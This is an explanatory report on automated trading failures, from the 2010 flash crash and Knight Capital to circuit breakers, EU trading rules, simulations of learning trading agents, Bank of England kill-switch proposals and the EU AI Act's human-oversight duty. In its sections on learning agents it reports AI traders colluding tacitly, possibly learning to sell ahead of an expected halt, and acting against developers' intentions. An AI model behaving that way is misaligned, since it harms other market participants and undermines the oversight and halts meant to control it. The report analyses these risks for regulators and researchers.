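High volume usually means that a market can absorb more selling, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands $h$ times in the next minute, and other trading contributes a constant volume $B$. Then

$$V_n = B + 0.09\,h\,V_{n-1}$$

With $h = 5$, volume settles at about 1.8 times $B$, and the program sells faster to match. With $h$ above about 11, volume and sales would both keep growing. These values of $h$ are invented, but fast traders did resell heavily to one another. The CFTC and SEC reported that in one 14-second period these traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of total volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

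The same company had made a sale of similar size within the previous year. For that sale, it combined manual trading with programs that used price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes for the whole sale in May 2010.

### How the fall reached shares

| Time (PM, New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The automated sale begins |
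| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast traders sell about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fall below 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level that morning; the futures exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and futures prices stabilise |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices |
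| 3:08 | Futures are almost back to their earlier level, and most shares have recovered |

Arbitrage traders spread the fall from futures to shares. When E-minis became cheap compared with the shares in the index, these traders bought E-minis and sold the shares, or sold a fund that holds them. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors as a group were selling about 30,000 more contracts than they were buying. Kirilenko and colleagues found that traders who probably included many arbitrageurs bought most of this excess. The two markets were tightly coupled because programs could buy in one and sell in the other before anyone had worked out why prices were falling.

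Liquidity then ran short in individual shares too. Many firms had set their trading programs to pause after an unusually large price move so that staff could check what was happening. Pausing made sense for each firm, but when many programs stopped together, their offers to buy and sell were withdrawn from the market. Some sellers were left with stub quotes, which were offers to buy at absurd prices such as one cent that market makers had posted only to meet a duty to quote. The data centres in Virginia acted similarly when each left the grid to protect its own equipment.

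### What the five-second pause did

CME, the Chicago exchange where E-minis trade, had a circuit breaker that paused trading if a chain of stop orders would have moved the price by more than six index points, or roughly 0.6 per cent. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, so one sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

For five seconds, traders could add, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. It then held an auction to set a single opening price from the accumulated orders. Five seconds is too short for a person to investigate a crash. If the pause helped, it was probably because new offers to buy built up before the next sale.

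Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC come back to the flash crash* reports that the exchange's chief executive credited the pause with helping to bring in liquidity. He had an interest in saying so, and prices might have turned anyway, but the fall stopped at that moment. But the pause covered only futures, and the prices of some individual shares kept collapsing for several minutes.

### The dispute over what caused the crash

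The regulators treated the automated sale as the trigger, but their own figures show that heavy selling was not enough by itself to cause a crash. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 or so afterwards, while prices were recovering. The selling did more damage before the pause, when traders were already nervous and offers to buy were disappearing.

The type of order matters too. The data company Nanex argued that the program never sent orders that would trade at once against existing offers, so it would have waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen, whose study Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which do trade at once.

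US authorities later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, but how much he affected the crash remains disputed.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether fast traders had behaved differently during the crash. They picked out traders who bought and sold throughout the day but kept their holdings small. The 16 busiest accounts, which they called High Frequency Traders, handled about a third of all E-mini trading over the previous three days. They called the rest Market Makers. For each second $t$, they related the change in a group's holdings, $\Delta y_t$, to its earlier holdings and to price changes $\Delta p$ over that second and the 20 before it:

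$$\Delta y_t = \alpha + \phi\,\Delta y_{t-1} + \delta\,y_{t-1} + \sum_{i=0}^{20}\beta_i\,\Delta p_{t-i} + \varepsilon_t$$

The coefficient $\delta$ was negative for both groups, so they tended to get rid of holdings soon after acquiring them. For High Frequency Traders, $\beta_0$ was positive, so they bought during seconds when the price rose and sold during seconds when it fell. Market Makers did the opposite. During the crash, the pattern changed for Market Makers but not for High Frequency Traders.

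This is evidence that the fast traders did not panic, but they could still have made the crash worse by behaving normally. Selling holdings quickly does little harm when plenty of others want to buy. On 6 May, their sale of about 2,000 contracts coincided with a further large drop in price.

Prices and holdings affect each other, so the study's equation cannot establish which caused which. The data covered only completed trades, so they could not show whether High Frequency Traders had withdrawn offers to buy. The regulators' report relied partly on an early version of the study, so the two are not fully independent.

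The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the planned sale. The program sold about 2,700 contracts a minute before the pause, so it could have sold them that many in just over two minutes if nobody else had been buying.

### How Knight Capital lost control of an order router

Knight handled about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split large orders from other Knight systems into smaller ones for exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the regulator's case, traces the fault back nine years. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

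1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped sending small orders once it had filled the large one.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the software. Nobody tested Power Peg again, so nobody noticed that it could no longer tell when to stop.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
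4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Knight did not require anyone to check the work.
5. On 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and switched on the old function. It kept sending small orders long after it had filled the large ones.

Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS. SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in response to 212 customer orders. This left Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and about $3.15 billion in shares it had sold.

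### Warnings that reached no one in time

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent the loss. From 8:01 AM until the market opened at 9:30, a Knight system sent 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. During the AWS outage, by contrast, engineers had so many alarms that they could not quickly find the useful one.

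Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to orders. Several kinds of trade ended up in that account, so the staff couldn't quickly tell where these trades had come from. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise an alert, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

Technicians then tried to fix the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which is often a sensible way to undo a bad update. But customers' orders still carried the flag, which now switched on Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

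The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could stop orders. Unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million per second, so an automatic stop at that limit could have acted after roughly a second. Human supervision was much too slow, because at that rate the positions would have grown by about $1.5 billion during a ten-minute investigation.

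Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks used test data to generate real quotes. It fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. After the 2012 loss, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### One firm's fault and an interaction among firms

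The defect at Knight was in one firm's systems, and the firm could have ended the trouble by disconnecting one of them, but other traders were still affected. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

In the 2010 flash crash, the mutual fund company wanted to sell, arbitrage traders wanted to profit from a price difference, and market makers wanted to limit their risk. There was no single defective program to disconnect, and checking each firm separately would probably have raised few objections. Safeguards also have to cover the market as a whole, which no single firm controls.

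| Control | What triggers it | Failure it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order check | a price or size outside set limits, or a duplicate order | mistaken orders | a stream of small orders that each look normal |
| Firm-wide capital limit | the firm's total exposure | a runaway program, as at Knight | many firms selling within their limits |
| Price band | a share's price moves too far from its recent average | trades at absurd prices | a slower fall |
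| Market-wide halt | a large fall in a share index | general panic | a collapse in a few shares |
| Kill function | a command to cancel open orders | a program that its owner cannot otherwise stop | trades already completed |

### Limits before an order reaches the market

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The rule requires firms with direct access to US markets to block orders that would exceed their capital limits or customers' credit limits. They must also block mistaken orders, including duplicates. Each firm's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

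A useful capital limit has to include orders that have not yet traded. If $E$ is the value of a firm's present positions, $O$ the value of its open orders and $N$ the value of a new order, a simple version of the check is

$$E + O + N \le L$$

Suppose a firm has a limit of $10 million, with $6 million in positions and $3 million in open orders. The check rejects a new $2 million order because the total could reach $11 million. If the check left out open orders, it would count only $8 million and accept the order. Knight's position limits for some trading groups left out open orders in this way.

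Where a check is placed also matters. Knight had several controls on orders before they reached SMARS, but SMARS created the mistaken orders after those controls. Comparing the number of shares going into SMARS with the number coming out would have exposed the fault, and the SEC criticised Knight for not doing this.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

Within weeks of the 2010 crash, SEC chair Mary Schapiro (2010) told the Senate that the agency and the exchanges were designing a pause in trading for any share whose price moved too far. A more precise system, called limit up-limit down, began in 2013. For most of the day, it prevents exchanges from trading a large company's shares at prices more than 5 per cent above or below their average over the previous five minutes.

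If a share has averaged $40, for example, the band runs from $38 to $42. When the lowest offer to sell reaches $38 and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The band prevents trades at one cent, but it moves with the average, so it can follow a steady decline.

Market-wide trading halts are based on falls in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 per cent normally stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The 2010 rules instead required a fall of at least 10 per cent in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. That index fell about 9 per cent at its worst on 6 May, so there was no market-wide halt.

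### Whether halts calm markets or bring selling forward

A halt gives people time to correct errors and look for buyers. But traders who expect one may rush to sell before they lose the chance, pushing the price towards the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Researchers have also proposed halts for AI agents, which might likewise rush to act before a halt they expect.

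*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market with a trading halt. In the model, the prospect of a halt lowers prices and makes them more volatile, which raises the chance that they reach the threshold that triggers it. The model shows how this effect could arise among rational investors, but it does not measure the effect's size in real markets.

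Evidence from exchanges is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied daily price limits in Taiwan and found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit. They found only weak evidence of this at the lower limit, which matters more in a crash. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction. Traders may have less reason to rush if they expect trading to resume within minutes.

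China's experience in January 2016 is the best-known case against trading halts. Its new rules paused the market for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed it for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 4 January the market fell to the second threshold within minutes of resuming, and on 7 January it took about one minute. Regulators suspended the rules that evening. Investors had other reasons to sell, but with only two percentage points between the thresholds, anyone who wanted to sell after the first pause had to act quickly, before the market closed for the day.

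The American halts had a better test in March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell by 7 per cent on four days as the coronavirus spread but never reached the 13 per cent threshold. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded that the halts had calmed trading and found no significant magnet effect. These firms were judging a system they helped to run, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the halts. Still, the wide gap between the American thresholds may have limited the kind of rush that occurred in China.

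Pauses in individual shares can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. A fund's fair price depends on the prices of the shares it holds, so when some of those shares stopped trading, market makers found it harder to price the fund and had less reason to make offers.

### Testing, monitoring and kill functions in the EU

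The EU's financial markets directive, MiFID II, requires firms to control their trading programs. A supporting regulation requires limits on each order's price, value and volume, and on how many messages a program may send, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. Firms must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their open orders. A kill function would have stopped new trades at Knight but would not have reversed the 4 million that SMARS had already made.

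Firms must monitor trading as it happens and generate alerts within five seconds of a problem. At its average rate, Knight would still have built up about $12 million in unwanted positions in that time, so an alert works best alongside an automatic block.

On 26 February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published non-binding guidance for national regulators, following a 2024 review prompted by a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built checks into their trading, but that the checks varied and were not always robust.

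The Nordic crash illustrates the difference between a hard block, which stops an order outright, and a soft block, which a person can override. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Hard blocks stopped much of it. British regulators found that the trader could dismiss a pop-up containing 711 warnings without reading them all, and Citigroup sold about $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. According to CMS, EU rules require hard blocks and recommend soft ones. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* adds that firms should check the running total, so that a program cannot get round a limit by splitting a large order into small ones.

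ESMA also addresses firms that add human approval and then argue that their trading is no longer automated. The rules still apply if a program chose an order's price, size or timing and a person only authorised it. They do not apply if a program only identifies an opportunity and no program sets the terms of the trade.

Firms must test a program before use and after every material change. They must also check that their systems can handle twice their highest volume from the previous six months. Small adjustments can add up to a material change without anyone testing the result. For example, a firm that raises its order size by 1 per cent every week will place orders 68 per cent larger after a year. If another company supplies the program, the trading firm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

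When it announced the guidance, ESMA (2026) noted the extended use of AI in trading. It expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their programs' decisions, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. Under the briefing, firms should also consider new tests after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component. A firm that retrained its model every day, as Luo and colleagues did with BCOOLER, would have to consider new tests every day.

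## Trading agents that learn, and proposals to halt them

The programs behind the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital's losses followed rules that people had written. A trading agent that learns gets its rule from the profits and losses of earlier trades, so its developers may not know how it will act in a crisis. Most evidence on how such agents interact comes from simulated markets, where they act without anyone's approval. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said that firms in real markets still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. She also raised the idea of a switch that could stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash.

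### How a trader learns from profit and loss

Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, keeps a table with a score for each action in each situation. After taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and earning a profit $\pi$, the agent updates one score:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\pi$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much the latest result changes the score. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the old score is 5, a profit of 15 raises the score to 6 and a loss of 15 lowers it to 3. When today's trade affects tomorrow's opportunities, the formula also includes an estimate of future profit.

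Early in training the agent often picks actions at random, and later it nearly always picks the one with the highest score. An action's score changes only when the agent takes that action, so the agent may never again try one that did badly a few times.

The developer of an agent built on a large language model describes the situation and the goal in words, and the model writes some reasoning followed by a decision. The agent needs no table or trading history. New instructions can change its behaviour at once, whereas a Q-learning agent would need many more trades to adjust.

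### Investors deciding whether to withdraw

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank, compared the two kinds of agent in a simulated investment fund. The fund has 50 investors, each with a share worth 1. Twenty always stay, and the other 30 are AI agents that choose between withdrawing 1 now and waiting for a later payment. The fund can't sell assets quickly at full price, so it must sell 1.25 worth of them for every 1 it pays out. The investors who stay bear that loss. If $W$ investors withdraw, each one who stays receives

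$$\frac{50 - 1.25\,W}{50 - W} \times 2\theta$$

where $\theta$ measures the strength of the fund's investments and ranges from 0.4 to 1 in the experiment.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.7. An agent that stays receives 1.4 if everyone else stays, but only 0.92 if the other 29 agents withdraw. Each agent's best choice therefore depends on what the others do. Withdrawing is always better when $\theta$ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when $\theta$ is above about 0.77. Between those values, the agents could settle on everyone staying or everyone withdrawing.

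Anand and colleagues trained the Q-learning agents for 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times. The agents consistently learned to withdraw if $\theta$ was below about 0.56 and to stay otherwise. They coordinated well without exchanging messages.

Anand and colleagues tested language-model agents by sending the same prompt separately to 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1 model, with its randomness setting at zero. These agents also chose correctly when $\theta$ was very low or very high. In the middle range they split, because they made different assumptions about one another. Some stayed because they reasoned that the others would too, since that was best for everyone. Others withdrew because they expected the rest to withdraw, assumed each agent was equally likely to stay or withdraw, or prepared for the worst case.

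### How learning produced a run

In a second version of the experiment, the fund could fail. Its investments doubled in value with probability $\theta$ and otherwise paid nothing, so the average payment was the same as before. The language-model agents calculated this average and behaved much as they had without the risk. The Q-learning agents withdrew when $\theta$ was below about 0.85, although staying was better on average above about 0.77.

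For example, suppose $\theta$ is 0.8 and every agent stays, so that staying pays 1.6 on average and has a score of 1.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, each failure of the fund cuts the score by a tenth, and five failures in a row reduce it to 0.94. Withdrawing has a score of 1, so the agent now withdraws. The chance of five failures in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but such a run becomes likely over many thousands of rounds. As random choices become rarer, the agent seldom tries staying again, so it has little chance to correct the score.

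Each withdrawal also makes staying less profitable for the rest. Once 29 agents have left, the last one earns only 1.05 on average by staying, and a single failure pushes its score below 1. The result resembles a bank run, even though the fund's prospects haven't changed.

Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will also avoid cold ones. The effect weakened when Anand and colleagues let investors recover 0.75 after a failure while keeping the average payment the same. Slower learning only delayed it. Continued random choices would correct the scores, but outside a simulator a firm would lose real money on those experiments.

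Anand and colleagues also gave each agent its own slightly inaccurate estimate of $\theta$, this time without the risk of failure. The language-model agents now all reasoned alike, withdrawing if their estimate fell below a threshold, and total withdrawals closely matched the theory. When the estimates were rough, the Q-learning agents withdrew more than the theory predicted. But the differences in information prevented a complete run, because some agents stayed while others left.

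The experiment compared AI agents with a theory of rational investors, so it can't show whether the agents would run more often than people do. It also used a basic learning method and a single language model, and never put the two kinds of agent in the same fund.

### Collusion without communication

Learning traders can also harm a market by competing too little. Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated traders who used reinforcement learning to trade on private information about an asset. According to the survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), these traders sustained profits above the competitive level without any agreement, communication or intent. They did so by trading less on their information than competitors normally would, which made prices less informative and the market less liquid.

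A hypothetical example shows why traders can earn more by holding back. Two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its starting price. Every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1, and both traders pay the final price for all their shares.

| Behaviour | Shares bought by each | Price rise | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | $8 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | $6 | $18,000 |
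| One cheats | 4,500 and 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

Two traders both earn more if both hold back, but each could earn still more by cheating. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways trading agents that learn can avoid cheating.

One is the threat of punishment. If the other trader responds to cheating by buying 4,000 shares in later rounds, the cheater gains $2,250 once and then loses $2,000 in every round of punishment. Two such rounds make cheating unprofitable, and an agent that counts future profits can learn this by trial and error. In the simulations, this kind of collusion appeared only when prices were not too efficient and the gap in information between traders was not too wide. Efficiency probably matters because collusion can add little profit when prices already reflect most of what the traders know.

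The other is "artificial stupidity", the survey's name for a bias that all the traders pick up from the same learning method. A large order can lose a lot of money if the price happens to move the wrong way. After a few such losses, an agent may give large orders a low score and stop trying them, just as the Q-learning investors stopped staying in the fund. If every trader learns this way, they all place small orders and profit from one another's caution. This happens even in efficient markets. Anand and colleagues point out that the bias left the agents in their experiment worse off, while colluding agents gain from it.

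An investigator looking for messages between the firms would find none in either case. Researchers test for punishment by forcing one agent to change its behaviour and recording how the others respond. A regulator with access to the programs could run the same test. It would not expose collusion that comes from a shared bias, because that collusion does not depend on punishment.

### Whether real traders could learn to collude

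Critics object that agents take too long to learn to collude. The best evidence on speed comes from programs that set the prices of goods. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a newer learning method and found that two sellers could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36 per cent of the simulations, the sellers learned punishments severe enough to make a one-period price cut unprofitable.

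Running through 50,000 periods would take about 200 years at one decision per trading day, but 14 hours at one per second. The objection is therefore strong for an investor who rebalances daily and weak for a fast trading program, at least if the market stays much the same while the program learns.

Firms can also train in a simulator, but rival firms are unlikely to train their programs together. A program that has never traded against a particular rival can't learn how that rival responds to cheating. The shared bias may be harder to avoid, since two firms could acquire it separately by using the same learning method.

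The simulations are also simpler than real markets. Frick's two sellers have identical costs and face perfectly predictable demand, while a stock exchange has thousands of traders who come and go. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, notes that learned profits fell when agents could choose between more finely spaced prices. Basic Q-learning scores every price separately, so what it learns about $10.01 doesn't change its score for $10.02. A newer method that generalises between prices learned to collude faster, though it earned somewhat less. In simulated auctions described in the 2026 survey, language-model sellers colluded more when they could communicate, and some models were more prone to collude than others.

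These studies show that learning programs can collude in simple, stable markets. They are weak evidence about how often it happens in real ones.

### The Bank of England's position in 2026

In October 2025, Jonathan Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Hall is a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole British financial system. He named herding, in which many traders make the same move together, as a possible future risk.

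In January 2026 the Treasury Committee said that the "wait-and-see approach" of the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. In April the Financial Policy Committee's view was still that firms had not adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, according to the Bank's *response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

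In her speech on 30 June, Breeden said that existing rules were not written for autonomous agents and that firms probably could not keep "a human in the loop" for everything an agent does. This amounts to giving up prior approval as a general safeguard. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) describes the speech as her first signal that AI might need rules of its own.

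The Bank is studying herding with the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. In their Project Logos, language-model agents manage investment portfolios in a simulated market. Breeden said the project aims to find out which design features lead agents to herd. It could also test whether agents can take public goals into account and whether markets need new ways to halt trading.

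In November Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). He was now describing what agents could do as their use grows, so the warning is consistent with what he said in 2025.

The Financial Policy Committee met a week later. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), the committee concluded that agents doing more complex work with less human involvement would be more likely to act against their developers' and users' intentions. It called for strong access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited.

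The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of that use in October. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80 per cent used agents to support decisions under human control, 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with "conditional autonomy", and only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. The figures cover financial services in general, so they don't show how many of these agents trade.

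### What would trigger a kill switch

Breeden suggested investigating a market-wide kill switch but did not propose a design. Such a switch would go further than the kill functions that EU rules already require of each firm.

A fall in prices is the easiest trigger to measure, but exchanges already halt trading on that basis, whatever kind of program is selling. To act earlier or stop only AI traders, the switch would need a sign that AI was at fault. One possible sign is a sudden rise in the share of AI agents placing the same kind of order. But bad news can also make programs that are working properly sell together, and a halt would then delay a justified fall in prices.

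False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose AI causes a crash once every five years, while ordinary news causes 20 sharp moves a year. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the AI crashes and mistakes only 5 per cent of the ordinary moves for AI crashes would halt the market wrongly about once a year and correctly about once every five and a half years.

A person could confirm each alarm, but the steepest part of the 2010 fall in futures prices lasted only a few minutes. A regulator who needed ten minutes to investigate would probably have acted after prices had begun to recover.

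Any trigger based on sharp price moves would fail to detect collusion. In the example with two traders, the price moved by $6 when they colluded and by $8 when they competed, so the collusive market would look calmer.

### How an exchange would identify AI orders

To stop only AI traders, an exchange would have to know which orders came from them. Suppose a language model recommends selling a share, a manager agrees, and a fixed-rule program splits the sale into small orders. An exchange would label these as AI orders if it went by who chose the share, but not if it went by what sent the orders. Firms would also have a reason to avoid the label if it meant losing access to the market in a crisis.

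Business Quarter reports that when agents make transactions for customers, financial firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. An exchange could require similar information with every order, plus the type of model. Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators collect data on the types of AI that firms use and how they train them. Labelling orders in advance is more useful than investigating during a crash, but a firm would have to update its labels whenever it changed the model.

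A halt that applies to everyone avoids the need to identify which traders to stop. Anand and colleagues favour safeguards of this kind, including circuit breakers, because they work whatever type of AI is trading. The drawback is that people and sound programs have to stop too.

### What happens when liquidity providers stop

A switch that stops only AI traders removes their offers to buy as well as their sales. If AI traders account for $S_{AI}$ shares of the selling and $B_{AI}$ shares of the offers to buy, stopping them reduces the excess of sales over offers only if

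$$S_{AI} > B_{AI}$$

Halting AI traders can make a price fall further if it removes more buying than selling. Suppose traders want to sell 8,000 shares at once and there are offers to buy 10,000 near the current price. AI traders account for 3,000 of the shares for sale and 6,000 of the shares sought. A halt would leave 5,000 shares for sale and offers to buy only 4,000, so the price would have to fall further to attract more buyers. Liquidity fell sharply in a similar way in 2010, when many firms paused their trading programs.

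The switch could exempt market makers, but a market maker can also hold shares it wants to sell quickly. An exchange could instead let AI traders keep their offers to buy while limiting how fast they sell. That would protect liquidity, but it would also keep AI traders from getting out of a falling market quickly, and their owners might respond by offering less liquidity on ordinary days.

A halt also leaves the agents' learned rules unchanged. If a Q-learning agent had a higher score for selling than for its other actions before the halt, it will still have that score when trading resumes. The pause helps only if buyers arrive in the meantime or people correct or replace the program. To correct or replace it, firms would need a fallback ready. If agents train in a simulator that includes the switch, they may learn to sell before it is triggered.

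### Whether varied models would steady a market

Herding is less likely if traders make different mistakes. When one program sells because it underestimates a share's value, another that overestimates it may buy. Suppose each of $n$ traders misjudges the value with a typical error of $\sigma$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two traders' errors. The typical error of their average judgement is then

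$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If 100 traders make unrelated errors, their average estimate is ten times as accurate as a single trader's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average is only about twice as accurate, and adding more traders barely helps. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* likewise notes that the argument that markets correct naive traders assumes independent errors.

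The fund experiment gives some support to the case for variety. If all 30 agents withdraw, the 20 remaining investors keep 62.5 per cent of what they would otherwise have received. If only 15 withdraw, those who stay keep 89 per cent. Disagreement among the language-model agents could therefore make a run less damaging. It also made withdrawals harder to predict, so a fund manager would find it harder to decide how much cash to hold.

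The number of models in use is a poor measure of how much trading behavior varies. Thirty copies of one language model gave different answers to the same prompt, while the Q-learning agents made different random choices early in training and still learned the same rule. Running firms' models through the same simulated crisis and comparing their orders would measure this variation better. Researchers would also need to test mixed groups, which Anand and colleagues leave for future work.

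From 18 March 2027, British regulators will collect more information about the outside suppliers that financial firms depend on. This should help them see where many firms rely on the same AI company, but it won't necessarily reveal that two firms with different suppliers have trained their models on the same price history and may sell at the same moment.

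## The European Union's human-oversight duty for critical infrastructure

Breeden doubted that financial firms could keep a person in the loop for everything an AI agent does. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including some that help run infrastructure. Article 14 sets out this duty, which can apply whether a system acts by itself or only advises.

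The Act mainly concerns learned controllers, but it can cover other kinds too. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists expert systems and programs based on search and optimisation among the types of AI. A program that only carries out rules written entirely by people is not an AI system under the Act, so Amazon's traffic planner and the backup power systems in Virginia would probably fall outside it even if they were in Europe.

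### When a system counts as a safety component

Under point 2 of Annex III, an AI system is high-risk if its provider, usually its developer, intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The reason, given in Recital 55 of the Act's preamble, is that a failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt social and economic life.

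A component can qualify if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger health, safety or property. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council clarified that a system does not meet the first condition if its only aim is better performance, efficiency, automation or convenience.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify an infrastructure system as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, for example by detecting a dangerous situation, limiting the damage or supervising another safety system. A program that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre qualifies. The draft excludes programs that predict the load on a network and systems used only for cybersecurity.

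The draft adds a condition that a system is high-risk only if a national government has designated the organisation using it as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one grid company and not at another, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out. The condition is open to challenge because the directive defines critical infrastructure by whether an essential service needs it, not by who owns it.

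Under the draft, providers should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. That makes sense only if the backup is independent, unlike the backups at Amazon and in British air traffic control.

Some of the draft's examples are hard to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load, stability or shutdown is high-risk. One that flags anomalies for an operator to check is not, because it only adds to the operator's information. Yet the European Commission also writes that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category just by adding a human check. A company with an advisory system could find support in the draft for classifying it as high-risk or as not high-risk.

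The draft guidelines also treat the consequences of failure inconsistently. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes an example from the part on consumer products, a program that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The program counts as a safety component because its failure could cause a fire, an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning. For infrastructure, the Commission requires a safety function and leaves out dangerous failure as a second way to qualify, although the Act has only one definition of a safety component.

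The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions with authority.

### Four controllers under the test

The table applies the Act and the draft guidelines to four kinds of controller, assuming that a designated critical entity in the EU uses each one.

| Controller | Sector listed in point 2? | Safety component? | Does Article 14 apply? |
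|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre cooling (learned, acts) | yes | probably not | probably not |
| Grid switching (learned, advises or acts) | yes | arguable | possibly |
| Air traffic planning (learned, advises) | no | a question for aviation law | not directly |
| Share trading (learned, acts) | no | no | no |

Google built its cooling controller to save energy, and a separate control system enforces the temperature limits, which suggests that the controller's purpose is optimisation rather than protection. That conclusion would change if Google relied on the controller to detect dangerous overheating and shut equipment down, because it would then resemble the fire alarm controller. One could also argue from the gas appliance example that an energy-saving purpose is not decisive.

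The case for a high-risk classification is strongest for a grid-switching agent, because it moves power away from overloaded lines and can prevent a cascade. But automatic protection normally disconnects a line before it is damaged, and the Commission looks for physical harm, not just a loss of service. The draft also excludes a system that warns operators of a coming outage, partly because a false warning does not cause an outage. This reasoning does not account for missed warnings, which matter more if operators have come to rely on the system.

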